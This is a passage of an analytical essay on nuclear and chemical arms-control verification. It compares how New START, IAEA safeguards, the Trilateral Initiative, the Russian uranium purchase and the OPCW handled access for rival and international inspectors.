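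Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, defended the new method. Smith quotes her as calling it "the most important innovation in New START" because it gave a more accurate count. Anderson and McDonald agree that it was an advance. They argue that neither side would have accepted direct counting during the Cold War, and that decades of experience with inspections had made it tolerable. Comparing the number of inspections also makes the new regime look lighter than it was, because one New START visit to a missile base combined a check of the declared data with a warhead count, which had taken two separate inspections under START.

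START tracked how many warheads a missile could carry, which is the better guide to what a state might do in a crisis, while New START tracked how many it actually carried. New START's measure gave the other side more information about the current force and required the host to reveal something it could keep secret under START. So although the number of visits fell between 1991 and 2010, the two powers' willingness to show each other their weapons had, if anything, grown.

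Smith concedes that Russia appears to have complied, while adding that nobody can know for certain.

### Why access lasted

The two powers kept inspecting each other through the war over Kosovo, the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Russian seizure of Crimea. Neither side had inspection rights for a little over a year between START and New START.

Equal rights were probably the most important reason. Russia could inspect American bases in the same ways that the United States could inspect Russian ones, so neither government had to explain at home why foreigners could visit its missiles when its own officers could not visit the other side's. The number of inspections was not always equal, as the first INF inspections show.

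Equal rights also let each side answer obstruction in kind, and the threat was credible because retaliation would fall on the same organisation that had done the obstructing. According to Harahan, the American agency's operations directorate had one division that inspected Soviet sites and another that escorted Soviet inspectors around American ones. An officer who obstructed a Soviet visit risked the same treatment for colleagues in the other division. It is hard to prove that this deterred anyone, because successful deterrence leaves little trace. But the idea is consistent with the rules, which set out the host's and the inspectors' rights to complain about each other in nearly identical words.

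Both sides could also take problems to a joint commission, which met in private. Under START, this was the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which could change procedures without formally amending the treaty as long as it left the parties' basic rights and duties alone. The published text of the *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* shows how often it did so. Notes mark the clauses that the commission added or rewrote, and cite agreements numbered up to at least 28. The agreements covered details such as which routes inspection planes should fly, how to test satellite navigation receivers, and how many diplomats could come onto Travis to greet a team. Left unresolved, these small problems could have led to accusations of bad faith.

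The commissions were much less useful in a serious dispute. Mayhew and colleagues blame the INF Treaty's collapse largely on the two sides' failure to make full use of their commission. They argue that governments should raise suspicions early and in confidence, because neither side can easily back down once an accusation is public. That seems sensible, although quiet talks would not have helped much if, as Washington alleged, Russia had decided to keep a banned cruise missile.

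Inspectors could not have settled the INF dispute either, because their rights under that treaty had ended in 2001, years before the accusation. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors would have been visiting declared sites. Smith notes that the treaties relied on satellites and other national means to find secret weapons, and used inspectors to count the declared ones.

### How the inspections ended

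In March 2020 the two governments paused New START inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The interruption looked temporary at first. Both governments kept exchanging data about their forces, and in early 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, to February 2026.

When the United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, Russia refused, and on 8 August it announced that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. It said that Western sanctions, closed airspace and visa problems would stop its own inspectors from reaching the United States, giving the Americans an unfair advantage. Washington replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. Whether or not Moscow believed its own argument, it objected to unequal access and did not claim that American inspectors were biased or had misbehaved.

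Russia exempted all its sites from inspection at once, relying on a New START clause that allowed exemptions in exceptional cases. START had contained a narrower version, which covered only certain air bases and only "infrequent special cases". Neither treaty had a judge who could rule that exempting every site was an abuse of the clause.

The joint commission was due to meet in Cairo at the end of November 2022 to discuss restarting inspections, but Russia called the meeting off shortly beforehand. In January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to meet.

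On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said it was absurd to let Americans inspect Russian nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits on weapons, but it stopped providing the data needed to verify this.

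The United States responded in March 2023 by ceasing to send Russia its regular data on American forces. In June it stopped most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Russia did not change course. Retaliation had helped to protect access as long as both sides wanted to keep inspecting, but Russia had decided that it could do without visits to American bases, so revoking the visas took away access it had already given up.

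In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ran out if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. New START expired in February 2026, and in April Mayhew and colleagues reported that nothing had replaced it.

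## IAEA inspectors in the nuclear-weapon states

In August 2022 Russia closed its missile bases to American inspectors, but it kept a uranium store at Angarsk, in Siberia, open to the IAEA. The agency was still applying safeguards there in 2024. (Safeguards are the agency's record-keeping, seals, cameras and visits.)

The IAEA inspects only one facility in Russia, at Angarsk, and only one in the United States. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that great powers dislike international inspectors, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states are not obliged to accept IAEA inspections, and the IAEA gains little from carrying them out.

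### Why the five owe no inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Kerr and Nikitin 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). Article III requires every other member to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. That agreement covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, whether or not the government has declared it, and is meant to verify that none of it goes into weapons.

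An agreement like that would make little sense for the five nuclear-weapon states. The NPT doesn't forbid them to make nuclear weapons, so if an inspector discovered American reactor fuel being sent to a warhead factory, it would not be evidence of a violation.

During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries, and might steal commercial secrets, while their American competitors worked undisturbed. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civil nuclear plants to the IAEA too. By the end of 1989, each of the five nuclear-weapon states had a voluntary-offer agreement in force, under which it opens civil facilities of its choice to the agency. According to Hiroshima Prefecture's annual survey of nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation (2026), the five did this to ease concern that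 the treaty discriminates. That concern persists, and at a treaty meeting in 2025 the non-aligned countries again called on the five to accept comprehensive safeguards.

Under a voluntary offer, the state gives the IAEA a list of facilities it is willing to open to inspection, and the IAEA picks from the list. The state then supplies design information for each chosen facility and accounts for the material there, and inspectors visit to check. Unlike an ordinary member of the treaty, the state can later end inspection of a facility by taking it off the list, or of material by moving it out of the facility.

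The agency's annual finding on the five states is correspondingly limited. The IAEA (2024) concluded only that the material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use, or that the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), the agency reported that no material was withdrawn in 2022 from the selected facilities in France, Russia and Britain, which implies that some was withdrawn in the United States, China or both.

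### What the IAEA picks

The IAEA names the facilities under safeguards in its annual report for 2023, and the numbers and types were the same in 2024.

| | What the state offers | Facilities under safeguards | Which they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All civilian facilities | 1 | A plutonium store at the Savannah River Site |
| Russia | Facilities that Russia selects | 1 | A uranium store at Angarsk |
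| China | Facilities that China selects | 2 | An experimental type of power reactor in Shandong and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi |

The American offer is about as wide as a voluntary offer can be. The US government says nearly 300 facilities are eligible, and the IAEA inspects one of them. Russia and China offer much less. The agency's reports list the facilities it selected in those two countries but not the ones it could have selected, so they don't show how much of either offer goes unused. France's offer is better documented. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024. The agency inspected three of them, in ten visits that took 61 person-days.

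In 2023, the five weapon states had ten facilities under safeguards between them, compared with 126 in Japan, although Japan's figure includes planned plants and plants being dismantled.

Money probably explains much of this gap. An inspector who spends a week at a power station in Illinois can't spend it in Iran, and in Illinois she is checking for a diversion of nuclear material to weapons, which the treaty doesn't prohibit there. When the agency does choose a facility in a weapon state, it seems to want either to practice its methods or to reassure other countries. The Shandong reactor runs on hundreds of thousands of small fuel balls, which are harder to count than ordinary fuel rods, and the agency will need to know how to track them if China exports the design. The Angarsk store holds a reserve of reactor-grade uranium that Russia keeps for countries whose usual supplier cuts them off,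 so those countries have an interest in its being inspected.

A very wide offer and two narrow ones have each led to almost the same number of inspected facilities. That number reflects the agency's budget and priorities at least as much as anyone's trust in its staff. It is also a poor guide to how often inspectors visit. Britain had three facilities under safeguards in 2024, but its nuclear regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections that year, more than the 25 a year that START had allowed each side.

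### Refusing an inspector

The IAEA needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends. Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, which the American voluntary offer follows on this point, the Director General sends the government the inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government has thirty days to accept or refuse, need not give a reason, and can withdraw its consent later. The Additional Protocol, the supplementary agreement of 1997, is slightly more favourable to the agency, because a government that doesn't object within three months is considered to have accepted the inspector.

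If a state refuses an inspector, the agency proposes another. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action", which the agreement doesn't define. The Board could urge the state to relent, find it in breach or report it to the UN Security Council, but none of these steps would get the inspector into the facility.

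The agency can do little when a state rejects its inspectors, as Iran showed in September 2023 when it withdrew its consent to several who had worked there for years. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He condemned the decision as disproportionate and unprecedented but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it, and the agency carried on with its remaining inspectors.

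A nuclear-weapon state would have even less to worry about, because it could veto any action by the Security Council or end the dispute by taking the facility off its list. Under START, by contrast, the host could refuse an inspector only on a few set grounds.

Part of the reason for this difference is practical. If Moscow had rejected every American inspector, Washington could not have sent inspectors of another nationality. The IAEA usually can, so a single refusal hinders it less, and states have been able to insist on a broader right to refuse inspectors. That broader right therefore isn't good evidence that states trust IAEA inspectors less than they trusted each other's officers.

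### The American Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol was harder for Washington to accept than the voluntary offer, because it lets inspectors look for activities that a government has not declared. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the standard version requires a state to describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, its manufacture of certain equipment, and every building near a declared facility. Inspectors can visit such places with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes only two hours', and can wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. The agency calls these visits "complementary access".

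The United States signed its own protocol in June 1998, and Congress passed a law to carry it out in December 2006. The law's findings, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, describe the arrangement as "completely voluntary". Congress evidently didn't expect the IAEA to discover anything in the United States, but it hoped that American participation would encourage other countries, especially those without nuclear weapons, to sign protocols of their own.

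The most important restriction is the national security exclusion in Article 1.b of the American protocol. The United States allows no inspection of any location, information or activity that it decides is "of direct national security significance", and it doesn't have to declare these to the agency. START let the host cover sensitive objects at a secret base, but the American protocol lets the United States exclude the whole site.

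The law also requires several reviews of the sites that remain. Before the United States sent its first declaration to the IAEA, the President had to give Congress a list of every site in it, with the reasons for including each one, and certify that every agency with a national security interest in a site had examined it. The U.S. Code requires government officials to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times during inspections under the protocol. It also requires vulnerability and counterintelligence assessments of every site the IAEA may inspect, at least every five years.

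Some of the law protects companies more than it protects military secrets. Under the U.S. Code, no visit may take place without the government's authorisation and written notice to the site's owner or operator. The law calls for as few American escorts as possible. At private sites, it bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the two federal workplace safety agencies from taking part, presumably to keep nuclear inspections from leading to fines for unrelated violations. If the owner of a site regulated by the Department of Commerce objects to a visit, the department can seek a warrant.

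The last of these rules bars inspectors who are nationals of states that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism. It covers inspections under both the ordinary safeguards agreement and the protocol, and it is the only one of the rules that depends on who the inspector is. The President could already refuse an Iranian inspector under the designation procedure, so the bar gives the United States no new rights against the IAEA. Instead, Congress stopped the President from accepting such an inspector, and the bar may owe as much to domestic politics as to any assessment of the agency's staff.

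Screening inspectors by nationality is also a crude way to stop spying. An Iranian-born exile who still holds only Iranian citizenship can't come in, however many years she has worked in Vienna, while an agent with a Canadian passport would pass. The escorts, the exclusion and the assessments every five years offer much better protection, and they work the same way whatever the inspector's nationality.

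### The Russian and Chinese protocols

Russia and China also have Additional Protocols in force, but neither provides for complementary access. They require the two governments to supply information, mostly about nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons. The agency can use this information to find undeclared work in those countries, but learns little from it about Russia or China. The French and British protocols do allow complementary access, within limits. The American protocol comes closest to what ordinary members accept, and Hiroshima for Global Peace notes that the United States was the first of the five to host a complementary access visit.

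The state with the explicit nationality bar has thus also opened the most to the IAEA. Russia and China have less need for a bar because their protocols don't give inspectors access to any additional locations. Ranking the three states by the restrictions in their published laws would reverse their order of openness.

### The team at Zaporizhzhia

Russia's treatment of an IAEA mission in 2022 is a rare example of how inspectors' nationality matters in practice. Russian troops had seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine that March. The IAEA lists all six of the plant's reactors as Ukrainian, and Ukraine has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Any legal right to refuse an inspector therefore belonged to Ukraine, and Russia's consent mattered only because its soldiers controlled access to the plant.

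Arranging a visit took months. Ukraine's state nuclear company at first opposed one because it might lend legitimacy to the occupation, and the governments also argued about the route. Grossi led a team across the front line on 1 September 2022. The team's main job was to check the damage, the safety systems and the condition of the Ukrainian staff, but it also did some safeguards work.

The New York Times saw a list of the team's members shortly before they set out. The team consisted of Grossi, who is Argentine, and 13 experts. The countries named were Albania, China, France, Italy, Jordan, Lithuania, Mexico, North Macedonia, Poland and Serbia. Nobody came from the United States or Britain, which the newspaper noted Russia considered biased because of their strong support for Ukraine.

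This may well be why the agency left them out, but that is an inference, because a small team can lack a given nationality by chance. If one in eight of the suitable staff were American or British, a team of 13 chosen without regard to nationality would include none of them about 18 percent of the time. Still, the mix of nationalities does look deliberate, since Poland and Lithuania were among Ukraine's firmest supporters while Serbia and China were on better terms with Moscow.

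If Russia did filter inspectors by nationality, the filter was narrow. It admitted a Pole, a Lithuanian and a French national, all citizens of NATO countries, to a plant its army was occupying in wartime. It later let the agency keep a small team there permanently. Disputes since then have mostly been about access to particular places. The agency has complained that the plant's Russian managers delayed or refused visits to turbine halls and reactor roofs. Russia also cared about the findings. When Grossi declined to say in his first report who had been shelling the plant, Russia's ambassador to the UN said he regretted the omission.

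This is weak evidence of how Russia would treat inspectors at its own sensitive sites. Zaporizhzhia held no Russian weapon secrets, and Russia stood to gain from the visit because it wanted the world to blame Ukraine for the shelling. But the case is fairly similar to the American law. In both, a great power, or an agency anxious to satisfy one, may have excluded a few nationalities while accepting the rest of an international staff.

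### Distrust or low value

The weapon states limit the IAEA's inspections on their territory, perhaps because they distrust its staff, or perhaps because they see no point in inspections that can't uncover a violation.

The numbers support the second reading, at least for the United States. Washington offered almost everything, a list of nearly 300 facilities, but the IAEA chose to inspect very few. A government worried mainly about the agency's staff would hardly have let them choose from so many sites, or let them into Savannah River, which once made plutonium for American bombs.

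India also supports this reading, because it shows that inspections can serve a purpose in a country with nuclear weapons. India is outside the NPT, and its protocol is as narrow as Russia's and China's. Yet the IAEA had 16 Indian facilities under safeguards in 2024, more than in all five recognised weapon states together. The difference is that foreign suppliers want to know that the uranium and reactors they sell to India aren't helping it to make bombs.

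France admits IAEA inspectors, and it also admits inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, to every French facility that holds civil nuclear material. Euratom's staff come from many countries and answer to a supranational body. This is evidence against the view that great powers reject international inspectors on principle. However, France helped to found Euratom and its partners there are close allies, so Euratom's inspectors are easier for it to accept than those of an agency with Russian and Chinese staff would be.

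The low value of these inspections explains why there are few of them, but not why they need a counterintelligence assessment. Congress clearly believed that inspectors could learn something harmful at American sites. Its precautions would make sense even if every inspector were honest, because inspectors file reports in Vienna and the IAEA has repeatedly faced accusations that its files leak.

The Russian and Chinese protocols do not provide for complementary access, and they do not show why. Inspectors use complementary access visits to look for undeclared nuclear work, which a weapon state is entitled to have, so Russia and China could reasonably have seen no use for them. The two governments could also have been protecting secrets.

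What the host country gains from inspections may matter more than either explanation. The missile treaties let each side inspect the other. When the IAEA inspects Savannah River, the United States gains no access to other countries' sites, only a better argument for asking those countries to accept inspections. A government will take small risks for that, but probably not large ones. A better test of the distrust explanation would be a case where inspectors could learn something that other governments badly wanted to know, such as inspections of plutonium from dismantled warheads.

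## Weapon material under the IAEA: the Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked out how the agency's staff could check plutonium from dismantled warheads without learning how to build one. Mayhew writes in *Verification Is Possible* that Russia first proposed the project.

The Trilateral Initiative aimed to remove surplus weapon material from military use permanently. In 1993 the United States had placed ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA safeguards through its voluntary offer, but it could withdraw them at any time. Under the new system, a state would still choose what material to submit but could not withdraw it afterwards. The IAEA (2001) described the aim as promoting "international confidence" that the material would stay out of weapons.

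The IAEA's involvement was meant to reassure the NPT's non-nuclear members. Russian and American officers could have reassured each other by exchanging visits, as they were doing under START. But the NPT commits the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament, and without the IAEA the other members would have had only the two governments' word that the plutonium was gone.

### Why the inspectors could not look

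In an ordinary safeguards inspection, IAEA staff measure nuclear material as precisely as they can and take samples of it. Inspecting the plutonium core of a warhead, called a pit, in this way would reveal its mass, shape and composition, which are secret because each gives information about the weapon's design.

This was a legal problem as well as a security worry, because Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. The ban on assistance refers to states, not international organisations, but Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project for all six years, argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that it logically extends to the agency. On this reading, the United States might breach the treaty by letting an IAEA inspector from a country without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil, see the raw measurements of a pit, even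 if she kept them secret.

The IAEA could have sent only inspectors from the five nuclear-weapon states, since Article I does not forbid assistance to them. But then Russian inspectors would have been measuring American pits. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, says both governments classified even the shapes of their weapon components. Each would have wanted to hide its pits from the other's officers too, so the restrictions on the IAEA don't by themselves show that the two governments trusted its staff less than each other's officers.

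### How much to verify

The working group had to decide how close to the warhead the IAEA should come. It considered four levels of verification, which Shea describes, as do Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

| Level | What the IAEA would verify | The working group's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only material that the state had already processed until nothing about it was secret | Needed no new system, but the processing would be slow and costly |
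| 2 | Secret items as they were, without establishing that they came from warheads | Difficult but achievable |
| 3 | That each item really was a warhead or a part of one, including the model | Too great a risk to secrets |
| 4 | Warheads from the time they came off their missiles | The same risks as Level 3 |

The group chose Level 2. This let states submit pits without first melting them down, which could have taken decades. But this also meant the IAEA could not confirm that anyone had dismantled a warhead. It could confirm only that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, and a state could have filled the container with surplus plutonium that had never been in a bomb.

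This weakness mattered little for limiting how many weapons a state could build in future, because locking away a kilogram of plutonium has the same effect wherever the plutonium came from. But the inspections would have been poor evidence that a government had kept a promise to scrap particular warheads.

### Green light or red light

The three sides could find no measurement that would never reveal anything secret, so they chose to measure the plutonium fully and hide the result behind an information barrier, a device that shows the inspector only a pass or fail. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), a group of American, Russian and IAEA specialists who had been working on the design since 1997, describe it in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*.

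Technicians put a sealed container into a shielded chamber that has two kinds of radiation detector. The first measures gamma rays. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the measured energies show whether the container holds plutonium.

The same gamma rays show the proportions of the isotopes. Weapon designers want plutonium-239, while plutonium from power reactors contains much more plutonium-240. The item passes if the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which is true of the plutonium in both countries' weapons.

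The second detector is needed to work out the mass. Plutonium-240 atoms split on their own, and each split usually releases several neutrons almost at once. The detector counts these bursts to estimate the mass of plutonium-240, and the computer combines that figure with the isotope ratio to get the total plutonium mass. Suppose the container holds 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06. It would then hold 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of about 2.1 kilograms of plutonium if we ignore the minor isotopes. If the agreed minimum were 1.5 kilograms, the item would pass.

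The inspector never sees these numbers. The device shows a green light if the item meets a requirement and a red light if it does not. The minimum mass would be fixed in advance for each storage site, because an inspector who could change it and retest the same pit could narrow down the pit's true mass after a few tries.

The rest of the design was meant to keep secret data from leaving the box. The computers had no hard drives and held secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone opened the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cut the power. Shielding blocked radio signals in both directions. An operator could only press a few simple switches.

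The system also had an "open" mode, in which inspectors could see all the data from a test on unclassified plutonium. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating the mode, so in principle it should work the same way in both. But the Americans built two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000, and both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic data. Engineers spent a long time looking for the causes.

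### Keeping track of the plutonium

A green light was useful only if the container then stayed in place, so the IAEA planned to use seals and monitoring equipment in the stores and to recheck a sample of the containers. To decide how many to recheck, the working group assumed that a state could gain a strategic advantage by secretly taking back about one percent of the monitored stock. If one container in a hundred had been emptied, inspectors would have to check about 300 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty container. This assumes a large store and a device that never makes a mistake.

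Eventually each state would turn its plutonium into reactor fuel, and the conversion plant would contain secrets. The planners therefore proposed to monitor the plant mostly from its edges. Inspectors would use the information barrier to check sealed containers going in, and ordinary methods to measure the material coming out, because it would no longer be secret. They would go inside once a year, under managed access, to make sure that no warhead parts were piling up and that nobody had added an exit.

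### A machine that both sides must trust

The host has to be sure that the device will not leak its secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the host has not rigged it to show a green light. These checks tend to conflict, because either side could tamper with the device while examining it. If the host takes it away to look for hidden transmitters, the inspector will wonder what the host did to it, and the host will have the same worry after the inspector's checks.

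Inspectors normally check a machine by testing it on a sample whose contents they have measured themselves. Langner and colleagues point out that this was impossible here, because a representative sample would be as secret as the pits. The IAEA could use only unclassified plutonium, which might be quite different from the plutonium in the pits. The Americans were also developing a simulator that would feed artificial detector signals into the system, so that inspectors could test it without relying on material from the host. However, the simulator would test only the electronics, not the detectors.

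Cliff and colleagues describe two ways of supplying the machines. The IAEA could build them and let the states examine them, but each review might take 18 months. Mayhew adds that a state might reject a machine without giving a reason, or not return it. The working group preferred the second way, in which the states would build several identical copies. The IAEA would take one away to examine and seal the others until it needed them.

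This arrangement is clever if the IAEA chooses at random. If the host rigged only one copy, that copy would be as likely to go to the IAEA's laboratory as to any given place in the store. A host that rigged every copy would be relying on the laboratory to miss the fault. But the laboratory might well miss a few altered lines of code or a switch that responded only to a particular container.

American and Russian laboratories kept working on the device without the IAEA after 2002. Mayhew reports that by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. That solved much of the problem for the host, but the IAEA would still have to authenticate the device for itself.

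### Why no agreement followed

In September 2002 the three sides declared the work complete. In its final report, the working group said it had "found no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. Each state was then left to negotiate its own agreement with the agency. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) records that neither did, and the IAEA has never inspected a pit under the scheme.

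The working group was judging its own work, and its full report was still confidential in 2010. Its finding is also hard to reconcile with the unsolved authentication problem, unless the group meant only that nothing ruled out a solution. The three sides also had not agreed what to do if the machine showed a red light. Inspectors who could not see the data would have trouble telling whether the host was cheating or the detector was broken, and they would have to decide whether to trust the machine's earlier results.

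Shea mainly blames the change of governments. The Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme agreed at an NPT conference in 2000, which included the initiative, and President Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. The timing only loosely fits this explanation. In September 2001 Bush's energy secretary and Putin's atomic energy minister met the head of the IAEA and told their staffs to complete a verification agreement. Shea thinks the two countries were very close to agreeing on a model text that November. The new governments therefore did not end the project when they took office, but they seem to have lost interest in it over the following year. Cliff and colleagues add that Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an actual agreement and did not get it.

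A separate deal had also drawn attention away from the Trilateral Initiative. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed that each would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. A different American team negotiated the agreement, and the IAEA heard about it only when the talks were nearly over. The agreement still provided for the IAEA to verify the disposal, so it postponed the agency's role without rejecting it. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016.

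The two states also disagreed about what to submit. The United States wanted Russia to submit about as much plutonium as it did, in the same form. The United States planned to submit whole pits, but Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Melting a pit destroys its shape, so the Russian plan would have revealed less even if the information barrier failed.

They had not settled what "irreversible" meant either. The IAEA could stop monitoring plutonium once it was practically impossible to recover for weapons, but the experts disagreed about when it reached that point. In the parallel plutonium talks, Americans thought that mixing plutonium with highly radioactive waste and turning it into glass would be enough to deter recovery, but Russian experts thought a state could undo this too easily.

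Mayhew thinks the three sides could have resolved these questions, along with the cost, if they had had more time. He is probably right about the cost, since one unofficial estimate was only $10 million a year. He may be too optimistic about authentication, which was still only half solved eight years later. But the governments did not ask for more time. They called the project a success and closed it. If the equipment had been the main obstacle, they could have kept the engineers working on it, as their own laboratories did. The better explanation is that the two governments lost interest, and the open questions made it easier to stop. Mayhew also points out that a feasibility study is easy to abandon, because nobody has promised to do anything when it ends.

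None of these accounts gives distrust of IAEA inspectors as the reason. This is some evidence that both states would have accepted them, since they spent six years designing ways for an international staff to inspect some of their most secret objects. The evidence is limited, because designing an inspection commits a government to much less than allowing one.

### American monitors in Russian uranium plants

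During the same years, Russia let American monitors into its nuclear weapons complex. Under an agreement signed on 18 February 1993, the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. By the US Energy Department's rule of thumb, that is enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia agreed to dilute the uranium until it was useless for bombs and ship it to America as fuel for power stations. GAO reported in 1999 that Russia expected to earn about $12 billion from the sale. Deliveries ended in 2013.

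The monitors worked at four plants in closed cities, where the Soviet Union had made its nuclear weapons and outsiders' entry was restricted. The United States could send monitors from a list of 100 people to each plant up to six times a year, for up to five days per visit. They also had a permanent office at Novouralsk in the Urals from August 1996, with two to four Americans who could enter the plant every day. By the end of 2005, the monitors had spent nearly 11,000 working days at the four plants, according to Benton, Decman and Leich (2005), in *Transparency*. Russian monitors could visit the American plants that received the uranium, but did so much less often.

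*U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Benton, Thomas and colleagues, 1999) describes how U.S. monitors checked the uranium from Russian weapons. Weapon components arrived in sealed containers. The monitors noted the serial numbers and had a detector held against the containers to confirm that there was highly enriched uranium inside. After Russian workers had cut the components into shavings, the monitors had the shavings measured too. They then watched the workers burn the shavings to an oxide, and they put American seals on the equipment for the times when they were away. At the end of the process, they could watch the plant mix the uranium with much less enriched uranium.

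Russia kept control of the most sensitive steps. GAO found that Russian technicians operated the American detectors while the monitors watched. The Americans could not enter the plants where Russia took warheads apart. In 1996 Russia agreed in principle to let them see the components being cut up, but the two sides were still negotiating this three years later because the components' shapes were secret. The Americans suggested covering the components with shrouds. The monitors also had to give 30 working days' notice of a visit, far more than START required.

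Money helped widen access. In October 1996 Russia accepted stronger measures, including American detectors and continuous monitoring of the blending, in return for $100 million paid in advance for future deliveries. But the first continuous monitor arrived two years late, and the last of the three blending plants did not get one until 2004. Washington decided that getting the material out of Russia quickly was more important than having full monitoring first, so about a third of the uranium delivered by the end of 1998 came from plants where the monitoring had not yet started.

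### Comparing the two

| | Trilateral Initiative | Uranium purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1996–2002 | 1993–2013 |
| Inspectors | IAEA staff | American monitors in Russia, Russian monitors in the United States |
| Material | Surplus plutonium, some of it still in the form of pits | 500 tonnes of Russian weapons-grade uranium |
| What inspectors could confirm | That an item held more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium | That the uranium was weapons-grade and that Russia was diluting it |
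| What the host stood to gain | Credit with other members of the NPT | About $12 billion |
| Result | A design and a draft agreement | Monitoring for about 17 years |

This is the closest available comparison of rival and international inspectors in the same decade. The rivals clearly got further, since they entered the plants and the IAEA did not.

But the two cases differed in more than who the inspectors were, so the comparison is not a fair test of whether that mattered. Russia badly needed money in the 1990s, and the uranium sale paid for the access, but nobody was going to buy the plutonium. The uranium was also easier to show. Workers destroyed its secret shape at the first step by cutting it up, and the monitors needed to know little more than how enriched it was. The diluted uranium also ended up in the United States, where the Americans could test it. In 1997 they rejected one cylinder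 because it did not meet the agreement's terms.

Where the secrets were similar, Russia treated rival inspectors from the United States and international inspectors from the IAEA in much the same way. The Americans could confirm that a sealed container held weapons-grade uranium, but GAO's sources said that even the continuous monitors could not show whether the uranium came from a warhead. The IAEA would have been in roughly the same position under Level 2. The Americans could not see the shape of a component, even with a contract worth billions behind them.

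The *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons* also gave the IAEA a small role, because the diluted uranium came under the American voluntary offer once it reached the United States. The two governments thus made the harmless last stage of the process available to the agency and kept the sensitive earlier stages between themselves. They may have feared leaks from the IAEA or, more simply, the United States may have wanted to watch the production of the uranium it was buying.

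American and IAEA inspectors also hoped to check plutonium at the same Russian site, a store at Mayak in the Urals. The United States was paying for the store, which was to hold plutonium from dismantled weapons, and the Trilateral Initiative had chosen it as one of the first places for IAEA inspections. The Americans wanted to confirm that the plutonium there came from warheads. GAO reported that, as of 1999, Russia had still not agreed to the American proposals. The trilateral talks ended in 2002 without an agreement to let in the IAEA.

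## OPCW inspectors in the United States and Russia

On 1 June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons and to send officials to watch each other do it. Negotiators in Geneva were already drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would give the same job to international staff. The two powers therefore had a choice of inspectors for the same stockpiles. The bilateral agreement never entered into force, and the OPCW's inspectors monitored the destruction.

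### The agreement of 1990

Under the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1990), each side would cut its stock to 5,000 tonnes of chemical agent by the end of 2002. Each would keep inspectors and monitoring instruments at the other's destruction plants continuously, and would inspect the other's former production plants. Each would decide for itself whether the other was complying, as under the INF Treaty.

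The agreement set 31 December 1990 as the target date for settling the detailed inspection procedures. Eight years later, the two governments still had not agreed on them, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Deadline Missed for Destruction of Chemical Weapons*.

If the agreement had taken effect, the OPCW could have limited its own work to measures "complementary" to the two states' checks on each other. Rules that the OPCW's members adopted in 1997 let its Executive Council decide this if the bilateral checks were consistent with the Convention and gave enough assurance of compliance, and if the two states kept the OPCW fully informed.

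| | 1990 agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | American and Soviet officials | OPCW staff |
| At destruction plants | Continuous presence | Continuous presence |
| Stocks allowed to remain | 5,000 tonnes each, later 500 | None |
| Suspect sites | Trial visits, arranged jointly | Challenge inspections at any member's request |
| Who judges compliance | Each government | The OPCW's member states |

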